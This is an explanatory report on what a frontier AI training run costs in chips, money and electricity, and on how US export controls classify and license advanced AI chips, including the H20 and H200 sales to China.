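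Converting H100e into training operations needs some care with the newest chips. An H100's 8-bit rate is twice its 16-bit rate. For Nvidia's Rubin the ratio is 4.4, according to Vladimir Nesov's reply to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*. A Rubin cluster rated at 100,000 H100e by its 8-bit speed therefore has only about 45 percent of the 16-bit speed of 100,000 H100s.

### What a frontier run takes

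OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has the highest estimated training compute so far, about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, according to Our World in Data. That is three times the worked example. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's 2025 model, Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so a cluster large enough now may be too small in a year.

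Some leading models need much less compute. backslashN reports that, according to Anthropic, most of the Claude models it released this year used no more than 10²⁶ operations, including training after the main run. Nesov points out that Anthropic's largest models may have used more. Even so, a developer with very good methods can apparently stay close to the frontier with a third of the worked example's compute.

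The table converts these figures into H100s and money. It assumes 40 percent utilisation, 16-bit numbers, and a rental price of $2.60 per H100-hour, which is Epoch AI's 2025 figure of $2 plus this year's 30 percent rise.

| Training run | Operations | H100s needed for 90 days | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most Claude models of 2026 (upper limit) | 1 × 10²⁶ | 33,000 | $0.2 billion |
| Worked example | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 100,000 | $0.6 billion |
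| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 163,000 | $0.9 billion |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.4 × 10²⁶ | 306,000 | $1.7 billion |

The estimates of operations are rough. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* explains that Epoch AI grades each estimate by confidence. The best could be wrong by a factor of 3 in either direction, the middle group by a factor of 10 and the most speculative by a factor of 31. About half of the notable models have no estimate, including many of the newest leading ones.

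Owning the chips costs less per run than renting them, but far more upfront. Epoch AI put the capital cost of a data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at $35 billion when it had about 700,000 H100e, or $50,000 per H100e. At that rate, the worked cluster would cost $5 billion. If it lasted four years, 90 days of use would account for about $310 million of that. This fits the published estimates of training costs, which also spread the price of the hardware over its lifetime. The most expensive run up to July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*.

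The final training run is only part of what a developer spends. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's compute for research and development cost about $5 billion in 2024, most of it for experiments, and a projected $9 billion in 2025. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, including compute to serve customers. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. So a company could train one model of frontier size for under $2 billion, but keeping up with the leaders costs tens of billions a year.

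Electricity is cheap by comparison, but it can be hard to find a site where the grid can deliver enough of it without interruption. CoreWeave's disclosures imply that each H100 needs about 1,470 watts, including its share of the server and network. The example cluster of 100,000 H100s would therefore draw 147 megawatts before cooling, about as much as 116,000 American homes. At 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, 90 days of that power would cost $25 million. Nvidia's newer B200s would reduce the load, since 40,000 of them match the 100,000 H100s and need only about 83 megawatts.

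The largest sites already far exceed this. SpaceX was aiming for about 1.4 million H100e at Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world. At that size, the site could finish the training run in the worked example in under a week if utilisation stayed at 40 percent.

### Five candidates

| | Money | Allocation | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading US lab | Enough | Enough for the run, but it limits growth | Supplied by its cloud companies |
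| Hyperscaler | Enough | Enough | Enough, with delays at some sites |
| Start-up with $2 billion | Enough for one run | Fails | Supplied by a cloud company, if one will rent to it |
| University | Fails | Hardly arises | Fails on most campuses |
| Middle-income state | Enough for one run | Fails | Fails at the size of the largest sites |

A leading lab easily has the money and compute to train a frontier model. Latent Space's *Anthropic files for $2T IPO in 2 weeks* puts Anthropic's cash at $134 billion. A training run the size of GPT-6 Astra's would have taken about 18 percent of OpenAI's end-of-2025 capacity for 90 days. OpenAI used only about half of its compute for research and training that year, and the run would have taken about a third of that share. These labs find it harder to choose between training the next model and serving the customers who pay for it. In March 2026, for example,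 Anthropic tightened Claude's usage limits at busy times.

The hyperscalers are in the strongest position because they own the chips and the buildings, and Google also designs its own accelerators. The five hyperscalers planned to spend almost $700 billion in total in 2026. Power has constrained some of them, and Microsoft still named energy as its main concern in late 2025. But owning compute doesn't guarantee a good model. Microsoft and Amazon each own more compute than OpenAI rents, yet Epoch AI judges that their in-house labs appear to be well behind Google's and Meta's.

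A well-funded start-up fails first because it can't get enough chips. With $2 billion it could pay $560 million for the worked run, but a cloud company with a queue of customers has little reason to rent out 100,000 H100s for only 90 days. CoreWeave owned about 520,000 accelerators at the end of 2025, and others had already reserved many of them. If the cloud company insisted on a one-year contract, the start-up couldn't afford the price of about $2.3 billion. A smaller run of 10²⁶ operations would be realistic, since a year's rent on 33,000 H100s is about $750 million, but that would leave little for the experiments that make such a run worthwhile. xAI avoided the problem by building its own data centres, but that cost far more than $2 billion and would take longer now that chips are scarcer.

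Universities have far too little money to train a frontier model. The National AI Research Resource, the American government's programme to give researchers access to compute, has $30 million for the 2026 fiscal year. CNAS calculates that the private sector is investing about $23,000 in AI for every dollar in that budget. If the programme spent the entire sum on H100s at $2.60 an hour, leaving nothing for other researchers, it would get 11.5 million chip-hours, enough for about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations. That is less than a fiftieth of GPT-6 Astra's compute and slightly below the usual estimate for GPT-4. Universities can still study and adapt models that others have trained, which takes far less compute.

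For a middle-income state, the answer depends on how large a cluster it wants. In a country with a GDP of $400 billion and average electricity use of 9 gigawatts, roughly Colombia's figures, the worked cluster would cost about 1.25 percent of one year's GDP and use less than 2 percent of the country's electricity. That would be expensive but possible. A site with 1.4 million H100e would need about 1.6 gigawatts, or 18 percent of the country's electricity. Its racks alone would cost up to $28 billion at current Blackwell prices, or 7 percent of GDP, and the chips would need replacing after a few years.

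Such a state would struggle to get even the smaller cluster soon, because it has no standing orders with Nvidia and may need an American export licence. Nvidia says its sovereign AI sales come mainly from Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and Britain, all rich countries. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* finds that just two countries, the United States and China, account for nearly all the estimated training compute of frontier models.

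Renting compute abroad would solve the power problem but not the allocation problem. The state could also invite a hyperscaler to build a data centre on its territory. This would raise the country's share of compute in statistics based on location, but the hyperscaler would normally still decide who uses the chips.

### Do cheaper algorithms and open models change the answer?

One objection to this calculation is that it treats the cost of a frontier model as fixed, when better algorithms keep lowering it. Nesov guesses that methods that became available in 2026 make a given amount of compute about three times as effective. If so, matching the model in our worked example would now take about 10²⁶ operations and $190 million in rent, which our start-up could afford several times over.

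Open-weight models widen access further. Their developers publish the trained weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run or adapt the model without paying to train it. In May, Epoch AI judged that open-weight models such as DeepSeek's were not too far behind the leading models in quality. A university or middle-income state that fails the test above can therefore use a fairly good model that it could not have trained.

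More efficient algorithms matter a great deal to anyone trying to keep a given capability out of others' hands. They weaken proposals to monitor only the largest clusters, as backslashN argues, because dangerous models may come to need fewer chips than the monitors are watching for. They matter much less for who trains the best model at any given time, since the leaders can use the same methods on bigger clusters. If everyone's algorithms become three times as efficient, a lab with 300,000 H100s still has three times the effective compute of a lab with 100,000.

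The leaders also tend to get new methods first, because finding them takes compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how labs spend heavily on experiments to learn which training methods work before committing to a large run. They can then keep the results secret. Outsiders eventually catch up through published research, staff who change jobs and their own experiments, but a start-up that can afford only the final run has to guess at choices that OpenAI can test.

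OpenAI's models suggest that efficiency doesn't make scale unnecessary. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI argued at the time that this was temporary, because OpenAI had found quick gains in the later stages of training and hadn't yet scaled those stages up. Epoch expected GPT-6 to use more, and GPT-6 Astra now holds the record for training compute. However, Grok 4 used more compute than GPT-5 without being markedly better, possibly because xAI lacked some of its rivals' methods. Compute and good algorithms each make the other more valuable, and the companies with the most compute are usually in the best position to have both.

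Open-weight models also need someone to train them. If their developers stopped publishing, as a company might once its models became valuable enough, everyone else would keep the old versions but fall further behind each month. Running a large model for millions of people takes many accelerators too, so a country that downloads one for free may still have to wait for the chips to use it widely.

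## Reading a chip export rule and testing a chip against it

Export rules can stop a purchase even when the buyer has the money, an allocation and the electricity. To find out what a rule does to a particular sale, ask which item it covers, how it measures that item, which destinations and owners it applies to, which uses it restricts, and how officials treat licence applications. Suppose Alibaba, a Chinese company, orders H100s for its own data centre in Saudi Arabia. Under the rule of October 2023, the answers are:

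| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Which item? | An accelerator, under entry 3A090 of the US control list |
| By what measure? | Total processing performance of about 15,800, against a limit of 4,800 |
| To which destination or owner? | Saudi Arabia needs a licence, and the buyer's headquarters are in China |
| For what use? | Commercial AI, though a military use would bring in further restrictions |
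| With what licensing policy? | Presumption of denial |

If the French cloud company OVHcloud ordered the same chips for Saudi Arabia, it would need the same licence but would probably get it. Both cases come from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

A company can still export a chip that requires a licence if officials approve its application. Depending on the review policy, officials start from a presumption of denial, start from a presumption of approval, or decide case by case. They can change that policy without changing the technical limits, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) did for chips such as the H200.

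### The American instruments

The Commerce Control List describes items by their technical features and gives each entry a code. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), created entry 3A090 for advanced chips and 4A090 for the computers and circuit boards that contain them. Some servers already fell under other entries, for instance because they encrypt data, so in 2023 BIS added a paragraph lettered "z" to nine other entries to cover products containing equally powerful chips. An exporter whose server falls under an encryption entry still has to check paragraph z.

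The Entity List names companies and organisations instead of products. A listed company usually needs a licence even for goods that others in its country can buy freely. In October 2023 BIS added the Chinese AI chip designers Biren and Moore Threads and their subsidiaries, with a presumption that licence applications would be denied (Rhodium Group, *All In*, 2023). A listed company can get around the list by setting up a new subsidiary under another name. BIS extended the list to majority-owned affiliates in September 2025, but suspended the change from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). Anyone selling to such an affiliate should check whether the suspension is still in force.

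End-use controls depend on what the buyer will do with an item. They can require a licence for a part that would otherwise need none, if the seller knows it will go into a Chinese supercomputer or a fab that makes advanced chips. CSET notes that knowledge includes awareness that a violation is likely, and that what one employee knows counts as known to the whole firm. The November 2026 rule on renting out computing power from data centres abroad is also an end-use control.

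Two further rules extend US jurisdiction to goods that foreign companies make. Under the de minimis rule, a foreign product falls under US jurisdiction if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of its value. The limit is 25 percent for most destinations, including China, and 10 percent for a few, such as Iran. For example, if a $10 million foreign machine contains $2 million of controlled American parts, they make up 20 percent of its value, so this rule would not require its maker to get a US licence to sell it to China. BIS can set the limit at zero for particular items.

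The foreign direct product rule depends on how a product was made. A foreign chip with no American parts can need a US licence if its designer used American software or the fab used American machines. Further conditions narrow the rule to certain products, destinations or buyers. The $10 million machine could therefore fall outside the de minimis rule and still need a licence under this one.

### Why TSMC and ASML comply

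The foreign direct product rule became BIS's main tool against Huawei. In May 2019 the United States put Huawei on the Entity List, citing national security and alleged violations of its sanctions on Iran. American companies then needed licences to supply Huawei, but TSMC could keep making its chips because their American content did not exceed the de minimis limit. In May 2020 BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to chips that Huawei designed and a foundry made with American equipment. Huawei could still buy other companies' chips, so in August BIS extended the rule to nearly any chip made with American technology if Huawei was a party to the sale. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September.

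TSMC obeys because refusing would hurt it far more than losing a Chinese customer. Its fabs need machines, spare parts and engineers from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. About three quarters of its revenue comes from North American customers, and it has fabs in Arizona, where American courts have jurisdiction. The rule has much less force over SMIC, which has already lost access to many American tools and operates where American officials can't inspect.

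Chinese chip designers also depend on American software, which gives the United States a second way to stop production in Taiwan. If a Chinese company uses that software to design a controlled chip, it needs a US licence even to send the design file to TSMC. CSET points out that foundries can't screen these files for the chip's performance and mostly rely on what the customer tells them. Later rules on foundries' checks are meant to address this.

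ASML's machines also contain American technology, and the company makes its EUV light sources in San Diego. But the United States has relied mainly on persuading the Dutch government, which has not allowed ASML to ship EUV machines to China since 2019. Japan added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to its controls in July 2023, and the Netherlands began requiring licences for the more advanced DUV machines that September. Taiwan requires permits for exports of strategic technology, and in June 2025 it put Huawei and SMIC on its own list of restricted companies.

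Dutch and Japanese export laws cover sales that American jurisdiction might not reach. They also remove a toolmaker's reason to replace American parts, since a machine with no American content would still need a Dutch or Japanese licence. In return, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* created a licence exception for countries with equivalent controls. When the United States extended the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking equipment in December 2024, it exempted exports from Japan and the Netherlands.

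### Calculating performance and density

American chip rules measure a chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add calculations a chip can perform each second at its theoretical peak, in trillions. The rule counts each calculation as two operations, as manufacturers do, so in practice TPP is the peak rate on the datasheet, in trillions of operations per second, times the length of the numbers in bits. If a chip handles several lengths, the highest result counts.

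An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. On 8-bit numbers it performs 1,979 trillion, and 1,979 × 8 gives almost the same result. The formula includes bit length because otherwise a chip would appear twice as powerful just for working with numbers half as long. The regulation excludes the doubled rate that Nvidia advertises for calculations with many zeros, which would give the H100 a TPP of nearly 32,000.

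The second measure is performance density:

performance density = TPP / area of the logic dies in mm²

The area includes logic dies made with non-planar transistors, usually at nodes of 16 nm or finer, but not HBM. The H100's die measures 814 mm², so its performance density is 15,800 / 814, or about 19.4.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets out these thresholds for data-centre chips, which date from October 2023:

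| Entry | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

A chip needs to match only one row, and 3A090.a takes priority. It covers the most powerful chips, which need a full licence. For chips in 3A090.b, the 2023 rule let exporters notify BIS before a sale to China and go ahead if it raised no objection within 25 days. (A separate paragraph, 3A090.c, covers HBM.)

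Chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres get easier treatment. The entry doesn't apply to them below a TPP of 4,800, and above it the exporter can use the notification procedure. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming product with a TPP of about 5,300, is eligible for that procedure. Officials look at a chip's features as well as its advertising, so relabelling a data-centre chip as a gaming chip wouldn't be enough to qualify it for the easier treatment.

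A company also can't avoid the limits by splitting a processor into small dies. CSET explains that the calculation applies to the most integrated product, up to a whole circuit board. Four dies with a TPP of 1,500 each would count as 6,000 if they shared a board.

### Four chips under two rules

The October 2022 rule used a different test. A chip needed a licence only if it had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026). The table applies both rules to three Nvidia chips and to Huawei's original Ascend 910, which TSMC made before the 2020 restrictions.

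| | H100 | H800 | H20 | Ascend 910 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | 989 | 989 | 148 | 256 |
| TPP | 15,800 | 15,800 | 2,370 | 4,100 |
| Logic die area (mm²) | 814 | 814 | 814 | 624 |
| Performance density | 19.4 | 19.4 | 2.9 | 6.6 |
| Link bandwidth (GB per second) | 900 | 400 | 900 | under 600 |
| October 2022 | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
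| October 2023 | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Covered |

These results apply only to the control list entry. Huawei is also on the Entity List, which restricts its dealings with TSMC regardless of the chip's performance.

The H800 shows what was wrong with the first rule. Nvidia made it for China by slowing the H100's links to other chips and reducing its 64-bit performance, which is used for scientific work. Nvidia did not reduce the chip's speed on the calculations that matter for AI. The bureau had expected slow links to make the chips much less useful in large clusters.

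The loss in training speed was proportionally smaller than the cut in bandwidth. Suppose one step of a training run on H100s takes eight seconds of calculation and one second of waiting for data from other chips. At 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900, the wait would grow to 2.25 seconds, and the step would take 10.25 seconds instead of 9, or 14 percent longer. Programmers can reduce this loss by having chips calculate while data is on its way. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek did this on a few thousand H800s.

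The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that such chips offered "nearly comparable" training capability. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the bandwidth condition, so a high TPP alone was enough to require a licence. The change also covered several AMD and Intel accelerators, according to SemiAnalysis' *Wafer Wars*.

Dropping the condition alone would have left another way around the rule. A designer could have split an H100 into four chips, each with a TPP of about 3,950, which is below the limit. A customer could then have bought all four and connected them in a cluster. The density test prevents this because each chip would have a quarter of the H100's performance on a quarter of its area, so its density would still be 19.4.

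CSET notes that lowering the TPP limit to 1,600 for every chip, instead of adding a density test, would have covered gaming chips and discontinued data-centre chips that the government had no wish to control. The density test catches chips such as the Ascend 910, whose TPP is below 4,800. In 2022, TSMC could in principle have made an equivalent chip for a Chinese company that wasn't on the Entity List, but since October 2023 the 910's density of 6.6 has been enough to require a licence. Huawei's newer Ascend 910C joins two larger dies and has a TPP far above 4,800, so it requires a licence whatever its density.

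The H20 falls just outside every row of the 2023 table. Its TPP is 32 points below 2,400, and its density of 2.9 is below 3.2. Nvidia achieved this with a die as large as the H100's that delivers 15 percent of the H100's performance.

These limits leave little room for a more powerful chip. Above a TPP of 2,400, an uncontrolled data-centre chip must have a density below 1.6. At that density, even a die of the maximum size, about 850 mm², could reach a TPP of only 1,360. An uncontrolled chip with a single die must therefore stay below 2,400, and a chip just under that limit needs at least 750 mm² of silicon. A company could go higher by joining several dies, but a chip just below 4,800 would need about 3,000 mm².

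BIS can still restrict a chip that passes the published test by writing to its maker, as it did in 2025 when it required a licence for the H20. Rhodium Group read the 2023 rule as a warning not to spend money designing chips for the Chinese market, because BIS would extend the limits to cover them. Arnold & Porter's *Higher Fences and an Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes a "gray zone" of chips that stay below a threshold but defeat its purpose. A calculation like the one above shows what the regulation covers today, but a company deciding whether to develop a chip over several years also has to guess what BIS will do next.

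### From one company to many countries

The Huawei measures targeted one company, but in October 2022 the United States began restricting a whole class of chips for all of China, even for buyers with no known connection to the military. BIS argued that it could no longer rely on separating civilian from military buyers because China's policy of military-civil fusion moves technology between civilian companies and the armed forces, making it harder to tell who would use a product and for what. The uses it wanted to hinder included nuclear weapons design, missile development, military planning and mass surveillance.

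BIS put the rule into effect without first publishing a proposal. Companies complained about the rule's complexity and the short notice. BIS replied that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment and parts.

A year later, BIS had found problems with the rule's geographic scope as well as its thresholds. Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres abroad, so the October 2023 rule extended the licence requirement from China and Macau to 43 more countries, mostly in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia. It also applied a headquarters test in the rest of the world. An H100 for a German company in Germany needed no licence, but one for a subsidiary of the Chinese company Tencent in Germany did. According to CSET, this was the first time BIS used the location of a buyer's headquarters to prevent evasion. Chinese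 companies could still rent the same chips from foreign cloud providers.

### What the thresholds deny

Del Sozzo and colleagues compared 102 Nvidia data-centre chips released up to 2025 and worked out which ones a restricted country could buy under each rule. They then divided the TPP of Nvidia's best chip, the B300, by that of the best exportable chip.

| Rule | Best exportable chip | Performance gap |
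|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | H800 | 3.54 times |
| The thresholds in force in 2025 | H20 | 23.6 times |
| After the United States agreed to H200 sales | H200 | 3.54 times |

The first and last gaps are identical because the H800 and H200 have the same TPP as the H100. By this measure, one licensing decision therefore undid the entire effect of the change in thresholds.

The 23.6 figure overstates the difference for training, because the B300's TPP comes from its speed on 4-bit numbers, which developers use mostly for running finished models. On 16-bit numbers, a B300 performs about 2,250 trillion operations a second, 15 times as many as an H20 and 2.3 times as many as an H200. The comparison also ignores memory, where the H20 is much stronger than its TPP suggests.

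A buyer can also make up for weaker chips by buying more of them, so performance per dollar is a better guide to what the rule costs. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the B300 offers 5.16 times as much TPP per dollar as the H20 and 2.57 times as much as the H200. A country limited to H20s would pay about five times as much as a B300 buyer for the same rated performance, plus the cost of extra buildings, power and networking. If it could get enough chips, the thresholds would mainly make computing power much more expensive rather than keep the country from getting it.

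Fixed thresholds become stricter as chips improve. Nvidia's 16-bit performance has doubled every 1.43 years, so four more years at that pace would multiply it by seven. If the exportable chip stayed the same, a 23.6-fold gap would grow to more than 160-fold. The old limits on computers rose repeatedly to keep up with ordinary products, but BIS has not changed the 4,800 threshold since 2022. The RTX 4090 already exceeds it, and more gaming chips will follow. BIS will eventually have to choose between raising the limit and controlling more consumer products.

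### The AI Diffusion Rule

By the end of 2024 the controls covered China and the countries that BIS considered likely routes to it, but most of the world could buy as many chips as it could afford. In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule. It was meant to prevent smuggling through third countries and to keep most of the largest AI clusters in the United States and allied countries. It divided the world into three tiers:

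| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Top | The United States and 18 allies, including Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan | Few restrictions |
| Middle | Most of the world, including India, Israel, Poland and Saudi Arabia | A cap for each country, with exceptions |
| Bottom | China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo | Presumption of denial |

The cap for a middle-tier country was a total of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or 50,000 H100s at 15,800 TPP each. The cluster of 100,000 H100s in the earlier example of a middle-income state would have been twice the cap. At 40 percent utilisation, 50,000 H100s could carry out about 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. A run the size of GPT-6 Astra's would have taken them a year and a half.

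Newer chips would have used up the allowance faster. At a TPP of 56,000 each, only about 14,100 B300s fit within 790 million. Together they would have had about a third less 16-bit performance than the 50,000 H100s, because the B300's rating reflects its 4-bit speed. A country that wanted chips for training would have done better under the cap with H100s, although they would have needed more electricity.

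A country could get more chips than its basic cap in three ways. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year for one company didn't count towards the cap. A government could double its country's cap by agreeing to American security conditions. Data-centre operators that met strict requirements could apply for allowances of their own, which rose to about 320,000 H100s per country by the end of 2027. So the rule would mainly have affected who built the large clusters, and it favoured American cloud companies, which could most easily meet the requirements.

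Chip companies objected to losing sales, and many governments to being placed in the middle tier. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind and replace it. BIS stopped enforcing the rule but left it in the regulations. According to the law firm Pillsbury, companies had to judge the risk for themselves.

The uncertainty also extended to the headquarters test of 2023. Chips for a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary had needed a licence since that November, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed in guidance that they still did. A company might have concluded that the test had lapsed too, because the Diffusion Rule had moved it into a new worldwide licence requirement.

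BIS formally removed most of the 2025 Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the new rule restores the earlier list of countries and adds Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand because of the risk of diversion to China. US-headquartered buyers are exempt in those five countries if the exporter reports the sale. The foreign direct product rule still applies worldwide to advanced chips, a part of the Diffusion Rule that BIS kept. The country caps are gone, so a middle-income state now needs to know whether it is on the list and who will own the data centre.

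### Controls on model weights

The Diffusion Rule also created the first American export control on model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Limits on chips do little good if the trained model leaks. The new entry, 4E091, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, unless the developer had published the weights. BIS never enforced the entry and removed it along with the caps.

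The entry would have restricted copies of a model but not its use over the internet. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, from the law firm Wiley, explains that BIS has long held that letting a foreigner use software on an American server is not an export if the user can't download it.

The government departed from this position on 12 June 2026, when it required licences for any foreign national to use Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic shut off access for all customers to comply. The Commerce Department lifted the restriction on 30 June, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026).

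## Judging the sale of weaker or older chips to China

Case-by-case licensing lets the United States sell China some chips while withholding better ones. The aim is to earn money and keep Chinese developers on American products without helping them catch up. The United States has tried this with two Nvidia chips. The H20 was weakened for the Chinese market, and the H200 was an older chip that American companies had used for their own training. Nvidia now ships neither to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

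### What each chip is good for

The table compares them with the B300, which Chinese companies may not buy, and with the two versions of Huawei's Ascend 950.

| | H20 | H200 | B300 | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | 296 | 1,979 | about 4,500 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Memory (GB) | 96 | 141 | 288 | 128 | 144 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB per second) | 4.0 | 4.8 | 8.0 | 1.6 | 4.0 |
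| Operations per byte read | 74 | 412 | 563 | 625 | 250 |
| Approximate price | $12,000 | $40,000 | $55,000 | Not published | Not published |

Huawei's figures come from its 2025 roadmap. The prices are rough estimates that start from $12,000 for an H20 and apply the ratios implied by Del Sozzo and colleagues' comparison of performance per dollar.

The H20 has 15 percent of the H200's arithmetic speed but 83 percent of its memory bandwidth, which makes it much better at running models than at training them. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip must read the model's weights from memory. It then does only about two operations with each weight, a multiplication and an addition. If a model has 70 billion weights of one byte each, an H20 needs 17.5 milliseconds to read them all, so it can write about 57 tokens a second, compared with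 about 69 for an H200. The H20's arithmetic units are idle for most of that time, so it can serve up to 37 conversations at once before arithmetic starts to slow it down.

During training, a chip uses each weight on thousands of tokens every time it reads that weight from memory, so its arithmetic speed limits how fast it can train. The training run in the earlier example, which took 100,000 chips 90 days, would take 100,000 H20s about 600 days. Per dollar, the H20 is nearly three times as good as the H200 at generating text for a single user, but half as good at training.

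Training a model and running one overlap. In the later stages of training, developers have a model write enormous numbers of trial answers and reward the good ones, and an H20 is good at the writing step. A limit on a chip's arithmetic speed alone therefore restricts some kinds of training much more than others.

### The H20, banned and unbanned

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, or any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth or link speed. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, which covered $1.9 billion of chips it wrote off and its commitments to buy parts for many more.

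The US government reversed itself in July, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay it 15 percent of their revenue from licensed chip sales to China. The deal was legally questionable because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export control law forbids charging for licence applications. It also gave the government a financial interest in approving sales that its rules treat as a security risk.

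Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said in an interview that the idea was to get Chinese developers addicted to American technology. Beijing then told Chinese companies to stop ordering, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*. Very little money was at stake in the end, since Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October 2025, and 15 percent of that is $7.5 million.

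### The H200 and its conditions

President Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow sales of the H200, a chip over six times as powerful as the H20. In January 2026, BIS put the decision into a rule that allows case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is below both limits, while the B300 exceeds them.

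*A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) describes the conditions on these sales. An exporter has to certify that the sale won't materially delay American orders or take foundry capacity away from American customers. Shipments to China can't exceed half of equivalent shipments to users in the United States. The exporter must also identify the final users, including anyone who will use the chips remotely, and restrict resale. The chips have to pass through an American testing laboratory on their way from Taiwan, and the government collects a 25 percent tariff when they enter the United States. Taxing the chips as imports avoids the constitutional problem with taxing exports.

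The cap was generous. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that it would let Chinese companies buy just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese fabs were expected to make in 2026. If China had about a tenth of the world's 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, a million H200s would have increased its compute by about half. But the cap was tied to American purchases of the H200, an ageing chip, so it would stop growing once Americans stopped buying them.

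The condition about American orders is harder to meet than it looks, because HBM is the main limit on world output. 600,000 H200s contain as much HBM capacity as 294,000 B300s, which is about 5 percent of the accelerators Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make this year. Selling existing stock harms American buyers less than making new H200s would. Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, but with H100 rents rising, some American companies would probably have taken those too.

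Customer checks depend on officials having the time and will to make them. Times of AI's *NYT* (2026) summarises a New York Times report that the Commerce Department cleared New Matrix, a Beijing company with an empty office and ties to a blacklisted firm, to assemble H200 servers. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, pressed his staff to speed up H200 approvals, according to three people quoted in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Even a careful check before a sale can't establish where a chip goes afterwards, because American officials have little power to inspect data centres in China.

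### Beijing's permission

By May 2026 Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. But Kessler told Congress in July that exports so far had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

Selling these chips to China requires Chinese permission to import as well as an American export licence, and Beijing gave that permission sparingly. Early in the year it reportedly made some approvals conditional on buying Chinese chips as well, under a 70:30 ratio. In July, officials told companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, probably fewer than 200,000 in total, but should use Chinese processors first for running models. Reserving good chips for training is a sensible way to ration them. The United States had done the reverse by allowing sales of the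 H20, which is better suited to running models than to training them.

The first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, came in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company's American licence covered up to 100,000 chips but that most of them had to stay outside the mainland. At the end of that month, Nvidia still forecast no data-centre revenue from China, according to *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026). But it sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there in the quarter ending 25 October. The tariff on those chips would be about $600 million if customs valued them at their selling price.

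In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November. This fits a Reuters report, carried in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. The estimate fits the $2.4 billion in revenue less well, because it implies a price of $60,000 per chip, so some of the chips sold were probably still outside the mainland.

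According to the same Reuters report, about 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong. That number comes from two unnamed people and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, because at $40,000 each the chips would be worth $24 billion, ten times the quarter's licensed sales. If the number is right, Nvidia must not yet have booked most of them as sold.

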